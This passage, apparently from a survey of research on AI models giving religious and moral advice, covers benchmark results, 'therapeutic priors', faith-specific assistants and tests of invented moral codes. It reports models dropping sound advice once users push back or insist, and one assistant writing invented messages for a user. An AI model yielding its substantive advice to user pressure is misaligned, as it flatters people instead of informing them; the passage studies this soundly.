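The one-line statement mostly improved the first answer, and about one in six of those good answers later gave way, at least in part. The guide made far more difference to later answers. With it, steadfastness was −0.02 or better for the top three models, though GPT-5.6 Terra still lost 0.09 and Qwen 0.15. In pairs of conversations with the same scenario and model, when the user asked to leave religion out, the reply with the one-line statement conceded and the reply with the guide did not in 424 pairs, while the opposite happened in 54. The replies that conceded typically kept the practical advice and dropped the religious requirement.

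Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, found a similar effect on 120 Christian scenarios with 14 models. Giving a model general instructions to reason openly, cite only what it could support and refer people to human help raised its average score from 87.2 to 91.1 out of 100. Consistency, measured separately by comparing scores before and after the user reworded the question or added pressure, rose from 92.9 to 98.0. Adding the user's own denomination or preferences did not change the average score further. As with the secular control in FaithfulBench, some of the steadiness comes from telling a model how to behave as an adviser, whatever the faith.

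### The default therapeutic priors

Kadous and colleagues read a sample of unstated conversations with negative scores to find out what the models were doing instead of following the tradition. They found the same habits across religions and models, and grouped them into eight "default therapeutic priors", assumptions that a model brings to a personal problem before it considers the details. They think the models picked up these priors from secular counselling language in their training text, and that training for helpfulness then reinforced them.

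| Assumption | How it shows in advice |
|---|---|
| The user's own choice is the highest good | "Only you can know what's best for you" |
| An adviser should not direct | A binding rule becomes something that some people find useful |
| Boundaries are the main virtue in relationships | A difficult parent calls for distance |
| Guilt is a symptom | The model tries to relieve it without asking what it points to |
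| The aim is to feel better | Relief takes the place of repentance or obedience |
| No way of life ranks above another | The model avoids words such as "forbidden" and "duty" |
| Commitments are renegotiable | A vow yields once it stops serving the person who made it |
| Judging people harms them | The correction is too gentle to correct anything |

One example concerns Jumu'ah, the Friday prayer that Muslim men are obliged to attend in congregation. A man in a new job has a weekly client call at that hour. He plans to pray alone at work instead and wants help only with arranging that. Inkling correctly explained that Jumu'ah is a separate obligation. Then it wrote, "Only you can decide if deferring Jumu'ah for this season is acceptable", and called staying for the call a "strategic choice". The two judges scored the answer −1 and −0.5.

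This is substitution, though it looks like softening because a duty has become an option. In Inkling's answer, the man's own preference, which is the first assumption in the table, settles the matter, and the command to attend becomes one consideration among several. An answer from within the faith would probably have helped him ask his manager to move the call. Although the conversation used the unstated framing, Inkling's answer was plainly addressed to a Muslim, so the problem was not a failure to recognise the user's religion.

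In another case, an Eastern Christian who has betrayed a friend's trust wants to feel forgiven without asking the friend's pardon. Claude Sonnet 5 at first declined to help with this. When the user told it to stop pushing confession, it replied that someone who had done the inner work could move on, and that this "isn't avoidance, it's just landing the plane". The scenario's note cites the passage in Matthew where Jesus tells worshippers to make peace with their brother before bringing an offering. On that view, the guilt remains because the believer still owes the friend something, but Sonnet treated it as a stage of processing that was finished.

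These examples show why the priors are the most useful description of substitution available for religious advice: a tester can use them to know what to look for. A substituted answer may cite scripture accurately, just as Inkling described Jumu'ah accurately, so a tester needs to check the sentence that settles what the user should do. If that sentence appeals only to the user's comfort or choice, the religious material before it did not affect the recommendation.

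The priors also fit the pattern of scores. Buddhist and Taoist advice rarely conflicts with secular counselling, and those traditions scored well even when the user didn't name them. Catholic and Sunni advice more often involves telling someone that an act is forbidden or that a promise is still binding.

Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), who work with the faith-technology company Gloo, give a similar description based on a different test in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*. They call the models' default "procedural secularism", which avoids theological commitments, prioritizes autonomy and wellbeing, and relies on therapeutic language. Their standard example is advice to forgive a friend because letting go of resentment benefits the person who forgives. The recommendation matches Christian teaching, but the reason is self-interest.

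One study scored 20 models twice on the same 807 questions, first by general criteria for a good life and then by Christian ones. The average score fell from 78 to 61 out of 100, and from 79 to 48 on questions of faith. Much of that drop comes from the study's design, because any answer that omits a Christian reason loses marks under the Christian criteria. The drop measures how far the models' default answers are from one version of Christianity, and does not show that a user who asked for Christian advice would fail to get it.

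### How well the interpretation holds up

Kadous and colleagues describe the priors as a qualitative reading, and nobody coded the conversations blind. They also read only failed answers, so the sample cannot show how often the same priors appear in good ones. For example, a model may tell a Buddhist that only he can decide and lose no marks for it. A proper test, which the researchers leave for later work, would label each scenario in advance with the priors it conflicts with, then check whether those conflicts predict low scores.

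The difference between religions may come from the dilemmas themselves. The Catholic and Sunni ones include more questions of religious law, while the Eastern Christian ones more often call for repentance and prayer, which a model can recommend without forbidding anything. Another possible explanation is that the notes for the Sunni scenarios are stricter. The remaining difference is small for the two best models with the guide, with scores of +0.90 for Sunni Islam and +0.96 for Catholicism, compared with +1.00 for Buddhism and Eastern Christianity.

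The two judges agreed well. They gave the same score in 75.4% of cases and came within half a point of each other in 93.9%. Their correlation was 0.849 for unstated conversations and 0.684 for guided ones, where most scores were near the top of the scale, leaving little variation to correlate. Gemini, which was also one of the models tested, scored its own answers only 0.03 higher than Opus did. In the unstated and stated framings, either judge alone would have ranked the five models in the same order.

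Such agreement does not rule out a shared bias. If five models from five developers all lean toward therapeutic advice, the two judges probably do as well, and they might score it too leniently. Chao found signs of such leniency when GPT-5.4 played five reviewers, among them a Southern Baptist, a Roman Catholic and an Eastern Orthodox Christian, and rescored a sample of answers. In 92.3% of 1,680 comparisons, the ordinary panel of model judges had given the higher score, by an average of nine points out of 100. This evidence is only suggestive because the reviewers were simulated. The detailed notes in FaithfulBench should limit the leniency but cannot remove it, and any that remains would mean the models serve believers worse than the scores suggest.

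No human raters scored the conversations. Three reviewers, one trained in Sunni Islam, one in Judaism and one in Catholicism, each checked their own tradition's guide, ten scenarios and the judges' verdicts on them. All three are among the paper's authors. Their review led to corrections in four of the Jewish scenarios, which changed the average scores by less than they ordinarily vary between two runs of the same judge. Reviews of the other five banks were unfinished or not yet reported, so the Buddhist and Taoist scores in particular rest on language models' drafts of what those traditions teach.

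### The case for a secular default

None of this proves that a model should give religious advice to someone whose religion it does not know. The simplest objection is that it would usually guess wrong. Catholics were the largest religious group in the AllFaith survey, but advice based on Catholicism would have suited only the 21.9% of respondents who were Catholic. Guessing from a name or a country would be stereotyping. A believer can add what a secular answer leaves out, whereas advice from the wrong religion may be useless or offensive.

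Wingate and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that providers may reasonably worry about seeming to proselytise, and they do not want more religion in every answer. Expectation is an awkward standard, though, as one question in their own benchmark shows. When a model answers "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years, they count this as an omission because it leaves out creation narratives, but many believers would want that answer.

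The therapeutic assumptions also protect people. Chao gives the example of someone whose spouse cites the church's teaching on submission as a reason to stay in a home where they feel unsafe. Respecting the user's own judgment and being ready to recommend distance may prevent serious harm in that situation. Religious advice can be at least as safe, though. In the same study, instructions for Christian counsel raised the score for recommending pastoral, medical, legal or emergency help from 85.9 to 96.7.

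The argument cannot support the claim that the default is neutral. Kadous and colleagues fairly point out that each of the eight assumptions is defensible in secular counselling, but that together they form a moral tradition of their own. A model that treats vows as renegotiable is not giving a neutral answer to someone who believes vows are binding. A secular default is a reasonable guess about an unknown user, and a model could say in a sentence that it is guessing and ask whether the user wants to consider the question within a faith. This would be a very small inconvenience to a non-religious user.

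The argument also stops applying once the user has stated their religion or the question makes it clear. The man who asked about Jumu'ah gave Inkling enough information, and so did the users in the stated framing. For the Catholics and Sunnis among them, the five models still averaged only +0.40.

It is unclear how much of this anyone intended. Wingate and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour and Anthropic's constitution for Claude barely mentioned religion. They suspect that the omission resulted from other aims, such as safety and broad acceptability.

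### Blending one faith with its neighbours

A model can move away from its secular default and still give advice that doesn't reflect the user's own religion. In *Equivocation and Erosion*, Lad and Karr argue that models tend to equivocate between perspectives or blend them together because they learn from large and varied collections of text. This helps people who want a broad introduction to Catholicism, but it dilutes the tenets that distinguish it from other faiths.

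For instance, a model asked what happens at communion might write that the bread and wine are a meaningful sign of Christ's presence. Many Protestants could accept that answer, but a Catholic would find it inadequate, since the Church teaches that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. The model has substituted a general Christianity for a particular one. The therapeutic priors don't explain this failure, because the answer is still religious. Such errors are easy to miss in a moral dilemma, where a model might give Protestant advice about divorce and remarriage to a Catholic.

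Asking a model for more perspectives can make its advice worse. Chao tested an instruction to bring out disagreements among faithful Christians in addition to following the user's own preferences. The instruction lowered the average score by 1.9 points, with the clearest losses on core doctrines and urgent pastoral problems. The judges also flagged 54 of the 2,198 answers given under it for invented claims about sources. A survey of views is useful to someone explaining infant baptism to a family with mixed beliefs, but it can obscure the answer for someone who needs to know what their own church requires.

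### Advice about changing religion

A believer who is thinking of leaving their faith poses a different problem, because either the old faith or the new one could be the standard for the advice. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, a companion study to the AllFaith benchmark, tested 20 models on all 182 ordered pairs of 14 positions, including atheism and agnosticism. For each pair, a simulated user said they had belonged to the first all their life, now felt drawn to the second, and wanted the model's thoughts.

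GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1, strong discouragement, to 7, strong encouragement. For a religion *r*, let *J* be the average rating when the user wants to join it and *L* the average when the user wants to leave. Then

directional preference for *r* = *J* − *L*

A model can encourage every change of religion, or discourage every one, without favouring any religion, and the researchers regard both policies as coherent. The preference is nonzero when a model encourages people to enter a religion more than it encourages them to leave it, or the reverse.

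Every model treated some religions better than others. On average, they favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Gina Christian of OSV News reports in *AI models overlook religion, but also favor some faiths* that all 20 models preferred Catholicism. The models were 67% less likely to encourage joining the Jehovah's Witnesses than joining the Catholic Church, and 58% more likely to encourage leaving the Witnesses than leaving the Church.

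These averages are a poor guide to any single chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned toward Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 leaned against it, so the average looks balanced even though hardly any of the models are. Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of faith in general, while the others tended to encourage them. Grok 4.20 showed the strongest preferences. The models were trained on broadly similar text, so differences this large suggest that post-training plays a large part, as the researchers suppose.

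A model may treat religions differently for reasons other than prejudice, since some religions don't seek converts and some make leaving very hard. When a simulated Jewish user was drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members report suffering greatly psychologically when they leave. A friend might reasonably give the same warning. The study did not check which differences had such a factual basis, and its prompt didn't mention the user's reasons, family circumstances or doubts. The researchers also told the judge that its task was to detect bias, which may have influenced its ratings.

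The results show that a model can speak favorably of a religion without giving advice that is faithful to it. Models in this study spoke well of becoming Catholic, but in FaithfulBench the advice to undeclared Catholics scored slightly below zero. In one answer, Llama 4 Maverick told a Catholic drawn to agnosticism to explore the doubts through prayer and scripture. A priest might say the same, but an agnostic would object that this begs the question. A user in this position can avoid the problem by asking for two separate answers, one from a committed Catholic and one from a committed agnostic.

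### Asking for advice from within a faith

Believers who know what they want can correct for much of the default themselves. The man with the Friday client call might write:

> I am a practising Sunni Muslim and want to live by my faith. My new job has a weekly client call during Jumu'ah. First tell me what my religion says about this, and whether it is an obligation or a recommendation. Name the texts you rely on, and tell me if the schools of law differ. Then help me meet the requirement, including what to say to my manager. If I complain later that this is too awkward, treat that as a practical problem to solve and keep to the requirement. If I ask you to leave religion out of it, check first that I mean it. If your own view differs from my religion's, give it separately and label it.

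The opening follows the one-line statement that raised the Sunni score from −0.05 to +0.45. Asking whether the act is an obligation makes it harder for the model to present a duty as an option. The instructions about later complaints address insistence, which was the most damaging kind of push. The check before leaving religion out lets an adult change the terms deliberately. No experiment has tested this wording. Because models sometimes invent sources when asked for texts, the user should look up any verse or ruling before relying on it. Where the schools disagree or the stakes are high, the next step is to ask a scholar who knows the user's circumstances.

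## Building an assistant for one religion

A developer whose users all share a religion can write the instructions once, so that believers don't have to repeat a carefully worded request in every conversation. The simplest way is to put a guide in the prompt that describes the users and how a good adviser in their religion behaves. With retrieval, software searches a collection of scripture and rulings for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The developer can also train the model further, so that it gives the tradition's advice without instructions in the prompt.

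### Ansari and the one-page guide

The best evidence on guides and retrieval comes from Ansari, an Islamic assistant that adds retrieval and its own instructions to a commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *JaleesBench*, Kadous and Olsen, who also worked on FaithfulBench, compared Ansari with that base model and six others. They took 140 dilemmas from *Riyāḍ al-Ṣāliḥīn*, a thirteenth-century collection of Qur'anic verses and hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did) arranged by virtue. FaithfulBench reused these dilemmas for Sunni Islam, with the same framings, pushes and scale from −1 to +1. The scores below were measured after the user's push.

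| System | Faith unstated | Faith stated | With the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | +0.48 | +0.53 | +0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Ansari's base model) | −0.26 | +0.28 | +0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.28 | +0.73 | +0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.23 | +0.65 | +0.84 |
| GLM-5.1 | −0.18 | +0.38 | +0.81 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | −0.21 | +0.31 | +0.56 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.48 | −0.13 | +0.12 |

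When the user had not named a religion, Ansari led its base model by 0.74. Much of that lead came from Ansari's built-in assumption that its users are Muslims. One line identifying the user as a practising Muslim cut the lead to 0.25. With the guide, Ansari trailed by 0.04, a difference too small to mean much. The two systems tied in 594 of those 840 conversations, and the base model did better in 144 and worse in 102.

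The guide is a page long and contains hardly any rulings. It tells the model to give practical help, correct people gradually, and never invent verses. When a user wants help with something forbidden, the model should refuse but look for a permitted way to meet the same need. It should refer questions on which scholars disagree to a scholar who can hear the user's full circumstances.

Retrieval therefore added little on these dilemmas once the model had good instructions. It may add more on questions where the legal schools differ, since looking up the texts ought to help there. Kadous and Olsen chose a source that Muslims of every legal school read, which kept disputed rulings out of the test. Even without them, Ansari more often held to the exact ruling on matters such as the dawn prayer and the making of images, where the guided base model softened it. But across all 42 dilemmas about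 specifically Islamic practices, the guided base model scored slightly higher, at +0.66 to Ansari's +0.61.

A guide isn't enough for every model. Qwen3-235B reached only +0.12 with it, while GLM-5.1, another open-weight model, rose from −0.18 to +0.81. Turning on extra reasoning for three of the models changed their scores by at most 0.05. A developer choosing a base model should compare the candidates with the guide in place, because GLM-5.1 scores poorly without it but nearly matches Claude Sonnet 4.6 with it.

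In *Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026*, Graham and Noble (2026) tested 46 models for the French-speaking evangelical network Évangile 21. They found that ethics scores changed significantly when a question included the words "according to Christianity".

### One instruction about pressure

Ansari's retrieval and instructions improved its advice but did not make it any steadier under pressure from users. When users complained of being judged, Ansari's score fell by 0.60 and its base model's by 0.59. Personal appeals lowered both scores by nearly the same amount.

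Kadous and Olsen then added one instruction to Ansari's system prompt. Ansari could change how it speaks but not what it advises, and was not to withdraw sound advice because the user is insistent, hurt or wants religion left out. They tried this first on ten dilemmas outside the test, then on all 140 in the test. The average loss after a push shrank from 0.29 to 0.05, and Ansari's score with the faith unstated rose from +0.48 to +0.84.

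That is also well above the +0.66 that Ansari reached with the full guide, although the guide contains a similar instruction ("Softening your manner is kindness; softening the truth is betrayal"). The difference may be due to the guide being in the user's message and the new instruction being in the system prompt. Some caution is in order because the researchers drew the instruction from the benchmark's own scoring rules and tested it only against the benchmark's six kinds of push.

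The instruction also settles the dispute over whether a user may set religion aside for Ansari. A user can fairly complain if a general chatbot refuses to set religion aside, but that complaint is weaker against Ansari because the user chose an Islamic assistant and can easily ask a different assistant.

A steadfast assistant still has to distinguish pressure from new information. In one dilemma, a user wants to cut off a mother who constantly criticises them, then cites an online speaker who claims that Islam fully supports cutting contact. GPT-5.5 wrote the message ending the relationship, while Ansari declined and explained that refusing a parent's harmful demands is different from severing all ties. The judges gave Ansari +1 and GPT-5.5 −1. If the user had replied that the mother was violent, the same firmness could have done harm, so an instruction to hold firm should make an exception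 for new facts that change what the right advice is.

### The two brothers

Another user wanted to reconcile two estranged brothers by telling each one affectionate things the other had never said. Ansari retrieved a genuine text where the Prophet permits a well-meant untruth to make peace between people. It told the user the plan was "not only permissible; it is highly praised" and wrote the invented messages. The base model, working from the guide without retrieval, refused to invent messages and wrote truthful ones instead. Ansari's answer scored −1 under every kind of push, and the base model's scored +1.

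Kadous and Olsen describe this as confidently misapplying a real text. Their verdict is more doubtful than they allow, because the permission seems to cover exactly this situation. Muslim jurists have long disagreed about whether it allows outright invention or only ambiguous wording that the listener will take kindly. The guide does not settle the point, because its ban on invented quotations covers the Qur'an and hadith, not what one brother has said about the other. Scholars also had not formally reviewed the dilemmas, which Kadous and Olsen say must happen before any claim about what Muslims should do.

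Ansari's answer is still poorly reasoned, whichever jurists are right. It cited the text and gave a verdict without addressing how far the permission extends. An adviser reasoning from the tradition would have told the user about the disagreement, and might have noticed that truthful messages could reconcile the brothers without the exception. A tester can check for this kind of reasoning by changing the case until the text no longer applies. For example, the brothers might already be on good terms, and the user might merely want both of them to feel grateful. If the assistant still cites the text about peacemaking, it has chosen the text by subject without taking its condition into account.

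Ansari gave way to annoyed users even though it cited Islamic sources almost constantly, so counting citations would not expose the problem. On dilemmas with no Islamic content, Ansari cited the Qur'an or hadith in 97% of its first answers, while the general models did so in at most 4%. When the general models were told that the user was a practising Muslim, their rate on the same dilemmas rose to between 64% and 98%. A high citation rate therefore mostly shows that a system has information about its user's religion. The model that counted the citations did not check whether they were authentic or relevant.

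### When a religious reason excuses too much

Most of the failures in religious advice so far have been answers that were too secular, but a model can also accept too readily anything that sounds religious. In *Western, Religious or Spiritual*, Kucuk and Kocyigit (2023) asked several models whether acts that people generally consider wrong, and others that are doubtful, became acceptable when done for a Western, an Abrahamic or a spiritual reason. One question was about abandoning children at hospitals out of a sense of duty to God and fellow humans. Two models of the GPT-3.5 generation were more likely to accept an immoral act when the question presented it as religious.

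Both models are long obsolete, and GPT-3.5 helped write the list of reasons. The study is still useful for its other experiment, in which the models advised on everyday dilemmas and chose the principles behind their advice. They chose Western principles about 75% of the time. A model can therefore neglect religious reasons when it chooses the principles and still give them too much weight when a question supplies them.

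Journalists reported a more alarming case in 2023, when Indian chatbots based on the Bhagavad Gita condoned killing as a matter of duty. In the Gita, the god Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight a battle against his own kinsmen. Hindu readers have interpreted this in very different ways. Gandhi, for example, read the battle as an allegory of a struggle within each person. Few Hindu readers would treat it as general permission to kill. As with the two brothers, the chatbots' advice used words from a real text without accounting for who was speaking to whom and why.

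A developer should test for both errors. If the faithful answer to every test dilemma is the stricter one, the test can't detect an assistant that approves of anything if the user cites scripture. The test set should also include requests in which a user quotes scripture to justify cruelty or fraud.

### Knowing the law and advising by it

Developers often report how well an assistant knows its religion. Two tests of Islamic knowledge and values, which Kadous and Olsen summarise, illustrate the limits of such scores. IslamicLegalBench covers legal rulings and reasoning across seven schools of law and 1,200 years of texts. The best model answered 68% correctly, with a 21% rate of hallucination, or invented content. IslamTrust uses multiple-choice questions about ethical principles on which Sunnis agree, and the best model chose the agreed answer 66.5% of the time.

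The legal result is a strong argument for retrieval. An assistant that gets nearly a third of legal questions wrong should not answer them from memory, and a passage retrieved from a known book at least gives the user something to check. The guide only tells the model not to invent texts, and the model may still invent them.

Neither score predicts how a model will advise someone. Inkling correctly explained the obligation of Friday prayer, which would have earned full marks on a test of law, but then left the man to decide whether to skip it. IslamTrust comes closer to measuring values, but a model can easily agree that honesty is a duty. A harder test is whether it refuses to help a user lie when the refusal will annoy them.

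### Psalms in the prompt

Tim Hwang of the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence has tested whether models act on virtues they can identify. His benchmark, VirtueBench, puts the model in the position of the person deciding. Each scenario offers a virtuous option with a downside and a less virtuous one with a rationalisation. According to Kadous and colleagues, Hwang found that models which recognise the virtuous option in the abstract choose it far less often in these scenarios. Every generation of models did worst on courage.

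Hwang then placed psalms in the prompt, with no other guidance. In *Tim Hwang on The Pope's Encyclical, Aquinas on AI Cognition, VirtueBench* (2026), an interview, he reported a statistically significant improvement and suggested that the psalms invoke a kind of Christian reasoning the model picked up in training. The improvement appeared only in larger models. Scripture also changed how models played the Ultimatum Game, but only when they had room to deliberate. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

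These experiments show that scripture can influence a decision even when it is unrelated to the case. They are weaker evidence of Christian reasoning. VirtueBench is based on prudence, justice, courage and temperance, the four cardinal virtues, which Greek philosophers wrote about before Christians adopted them, so a Stoic would also do well. A psalm might work only because it is solemn and about right and wrong. The natural comparison is with passages from Seneca of the same length. If the psalms did no better, their effect would have little to do with Christianity.

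For someone building an assistant, psalms are only a supplement. They may make a model's answers braver, but they don't cover what a particular church teaches on subjects such as remarriage.

### Putting the guide into the weights

Kadous and colleagues report that a guide in the prompt loses influence as more text separates it from the dilemma, which is a problem in long conversations. They tested gaps of up to 12,000 tokens. The loss was largest for Catholicism and Sunni Islam, where the guide is most needed. Their main benchmark placed the guide directly before the question, so its guided scores reflect the best case for prompting.

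A companion experiment, FaithfulWeights, trained Gemma-4-31B to do without the guide. The model first answers with a guide in its prompt, and a judge filters the answers. The model is then trained to produce the good ones without the guide, and a round of preference optimisation follows. On dilemmas held out of training, the model's score with the faith unstated rose by 0.78 after the first stage and by 0.90 in total after the second. The trained model scored higher than the prompted one at every conversation length, and its performance declined about half as fast as the conversation got longer.

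The gain is large, but the new dilemmas came from the same eight traditions as the training examples, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for a religion left out of training. The training also teaches the model to match a judge's idea of good advice, including any mistakes in it. A developer can correct a faulty sentence in a guide within minutes, but correcting the same fault in a trained model means training it again, so it makes sense to start with a guide and train only after people who know the tradition have read many of the answers.

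Training a model to continue the Qur'an or the Gospels does not teach it to advise anyone. Hutchinson's *Modeling the Sacred* points out that people often translated religious texts to win converts, and that machine-learning researchers then reuse these translations for other ends. Whether such use is acceptable also varies by religion. For *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), which trained speech software on readings of the New Testament, researchers consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the text too sacred for this use. The paper adds that this does not hold for all scriptures, since the Qur'an, for example, was originally not meant for translation.

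### Who can approve such an assistant

These scores all depend on someone's judgment of what a religion requires, and religions differ in who may make that judgment. A Catholic bishop can formally approve a book for publication, and a developer could ask for similar approval of a guide. Sunni Islam has no single office that grants such approval, so it would have to come from individual scholars or councils of jurists. A Protestant confession binds only the churches that adopt it. An assistant that Évangile 21 considered sound might still give a Lutheran or a Catholic the wrong advice about baptism.

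So far, the people who build the tests have mostly chosen their own authorities. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) says the company convened a panel for its Christian criteria, working with the Bible publisher Biblica and with theologians, pastors and psychologists. The Sunni reviewer for FaithfulBench was Kadous himself. He has studied the Islamic sciences for fifteen years under a recognised scholar, but he can't independently check his own work.

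Religious leaders have said more about the power of AI companies than about particular assistants. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching). According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, he calls for AI to be "disarmed", meaning freed from the assumption that technical power brings a right to govern. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the presentation, and the company has been consulting religious thinkers. Consulting them does not mean they approve, because the company is free to ignore their advice.

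Hwang would rather have religious groups train their own models, and welcomes the prospect of "a total free-for-all". Quartz doubts that a model trained on everything from Reddit to the Qur'an is a good foundation for a narrowly Christian system, however careful the prompt. The results for Ansari partly support both of them. A page of instructions brought ordinary commercial models close to the top of the scale, but Ansari inherited its base model's tendency to give way.

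Because the assistant inherits behavior from its base model, scholars can't approve it by reviewing only the guide and the library of texts. They would also need to read whole conversations, including what happens after the user objects, and decide which questions the assistant must pass to a person. When the developer replaces the base model, the approval should lapse until the scholars have read a new sample of conversations.

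## Reasoning from an invented moral code

Testers can check a model's answers about a historical or religious value system against the texts and opinions of people who hold or held it. For a code invented for a novel, a game or a philosophy seminar, the only such person is its inventor, and hardly any training text covers it. The model can't recall what the code implies, so it has to apply the stated rules to the case, even where the result conflicts with its default values. Testing is simpler in one respect, because a tester can work out from the rules what the answer should be instead of researching it.

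### An illustration: the promise to the dead

The Maren, an invented people, live by three rules, in this order:

1. Never let a person die whom you could save.
2. Keep every promise you made to someone who has since died.
3. Spare the living grief and discomfort.

A lower rule gives way whenever it conflicts with a higher one, however much is at stake, and there are no other exceptions.

In an easy case, a man promised his dying father a grave on the hill. It is raining, and his sister would rather bury the body in the village. In a hard case, Sera promised her dying husband to burn his letters unread. Their daughter, who can't remember him, begs to see them.

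To derive a verdict, write 1 for each rule an option breaks and 0 for each it keeps, in order of rank:

burn the letters = (0, 0, 1)

hand them over = (0, 1, 0)

The two rows first differ at rule 2, and the first difference decides, so Sera must burn the letters. The funeral gives the same two rows, with the climb in place of the burning. Sera's case is harder only because a present-day reader cares more about the daughter than about wet clothes. A model that gets the funeral right and the letters wrong has probably understood the rules but considered the amount of grief, which the ranking forbids.

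Rule 3 still applies wherever rule 2 leaves a choice open. The promise covers the letters but not Sera's memories, so she should comfort her daughter by talking about him. If a physician needed the letters to save the daughter from an inherited illness, burning them would break rule 1, so the verdict would reverse.

| What the model does | What Sera tells her daughter |
|---|---|
| Follows the rules | "I burned them this morning, as I promised him. Sit with me and I'll tell you how we met." |
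| Adds an exception | "He would have released me if he had seen you cry, so the promise no longer binds me. Take them." |
| Has her rebel | "I gave him my word and I am breaking it. The neighbours will call me faithless, and they'll be right. Take them." |

The second answer is substitution, because the Maren have no such exception.

### Following unfamiliar rules

Nobody seems to have published a test that gives a model a complete invented moral code with ranked rules and scores the model's verdicts. The available evidence comes from tests that cover only part of this task.

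Reasoning from an invented moral code involves following rules that differ from familiar ones. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) found that GPT-4 and other models of the time did substantially worse on familiar tasks when the rules changed, although GPT-4 usually passed a separate check that it understood the new rules.

Later, models trained to reason at length showed a related fault. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on altered versions of well-known mathematics problems and puzzles. One puzzle specified that a pair of rabbits was permanently infertile, but a reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth. On altered competition problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B noticed the new condition more often than its non-reasoning counterpart (82% against 76%), but solved a smaller share of the problems where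 it noticed the condition (49% against 59%). The margins of error overlap, though a second set of problems showed the same pattern. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the scores of two small models fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0% when the rules contradicted what the models had memorised.

The best current models have mostly overcome this problem when the rules are explicit. In the *Witness* puzzles (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the player draws a path across a grid under hidden rules. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.9 on a measure of efficiency relative to human players. With the rules written out, it scored 97.8 and solved all five levels in each of 40 runs. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, rose only from 8.0 to 10.1. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions matched perfect play in the strategy games that the researchers could solve exactly.

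Working out unfamiliar rules from evidence is still much harder. *SciGame* (2026) tests whether models can discover altered scientific laws by experiment. On laws from recent papers, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of attempts when it chose its own experiments. A designer should therefore write the rules out rather than rely on a few tales about the Maren to convey them.

Models also have difficulty imagining the rest of the society. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open what-if questions, partly drawn from a forum for people who design fictional worlds. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100, although GPT-5.4 scored the answers and may have favoured its successor. All six did worse on historical and social questions than on scientific ones, and answers repeatedly drifted back to real-world assumptions. A model might apply the three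 rules correctly to Sera and still fail to account for the Maren being wary of what they let the dying ask of them.

### Ranked values in the prompt

Unlike a grid puzzle, a moral dilemma can give a model a moral reason to prefer an answer other than the one the rules imply. In *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could apply a given ranking of moral values, though the values were familiar rather than invented. They wrote four dilemmas and, for each, 18 policies that ranked one value above another. An answer counted as consistent only if it followed from the case and the policy together. GPT-4 gave the expected answer 93.3% of the time, ChatGPT 68.1%, and GPT-3 53.2%, which is about chance. The expected answers are open to some dispute, since the majority of five human annotators matched them in only 58 of the 72 cases.

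The models did worst on the one dilemma that set a community's values against individualism. Rajesh eats meat, and he can get a home near his work only by deceiving neighbours whose customs forbid eating it. The policy ranked compassion for the neighbours' beliefs above justice. GPT-4 avoided applying this ranking by denying that there was a conflict. It told Rajesh to take the home because he could keep his diet "while also respecting the cultural beliefs of his neighbors".

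The results also suggest that specific rules work better than abstract ones. Models other than GPT-3 did about 15 points worse with abstract policies such as "loyalty over objective impartiality" than with policies that specified loyalty to whom. A model is therefore more likely to correctly apply "Keep every promise you made to someone who has since died" than "honour the dead".

Some codes leave a case undecided. If Sera had also promised her dead mother to preserve every family paper, the Maren rules would not rank one promise above the other, and the faithful answer would be that the rules don't settle the case. Rao and colleagues let the models answer "can't decide", but all their cases had a resolution, so they never tested whether a model would give that answer when it was right.

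### RoleCDE

The largest test of values that a prompt imposes against a model's defaults is RoleCDE, by Lai, Song and colleagues (2026). They began with 8,000 one-sentence descriptions of people, such as a trade compliance officer. GPT-4o expanded each into a profile and put the person in a situation that called for a decision. It then listed three conventional values that applied and wrote a personal value that opposed them. Finally, it wrote an easy, a medium and a hard dilemma for each situation. After the researchers removed 43 faulty situations, 7,957 remained, with 23,871 dilemmas. (The published abstract gives nearly 240,000, apparently by mistake.)

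Four people rated how clearly each pair of values conflicted. In 32% of cases at least one of them found the conflict less than clear, and a fifth person decided.

In one hard dilemma, the character is a community leader assigned to value individual autonomy and personal gain above the community. An influential resident will withdraw support from local projects unless she gives in to personal demands. Option A protects harmony and fairness at some risk to her career, and option B gives the resident what they want. Qwen2.5-7B chose A because harmony "aligns with my core values". This is substitution, because the prompt had assigned her the opposite value.

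A model judge sorted the answers into four types. In role-following (RF) the model chooses the assigned value without weighing the other side, and in role-compromise (RC) it chooses that value after weighing both. Alignment-compromise (AC) and alignment-following (AF) are the same two types for the conventional values. The main score is the decision bias ratio, the share of answers that side with the assigned value:

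DBR = (RF + RC) / (RF + RC + AC + AF)

| Model | RF | RC | AC | AF | DBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 30% | 27% | 15% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 19% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
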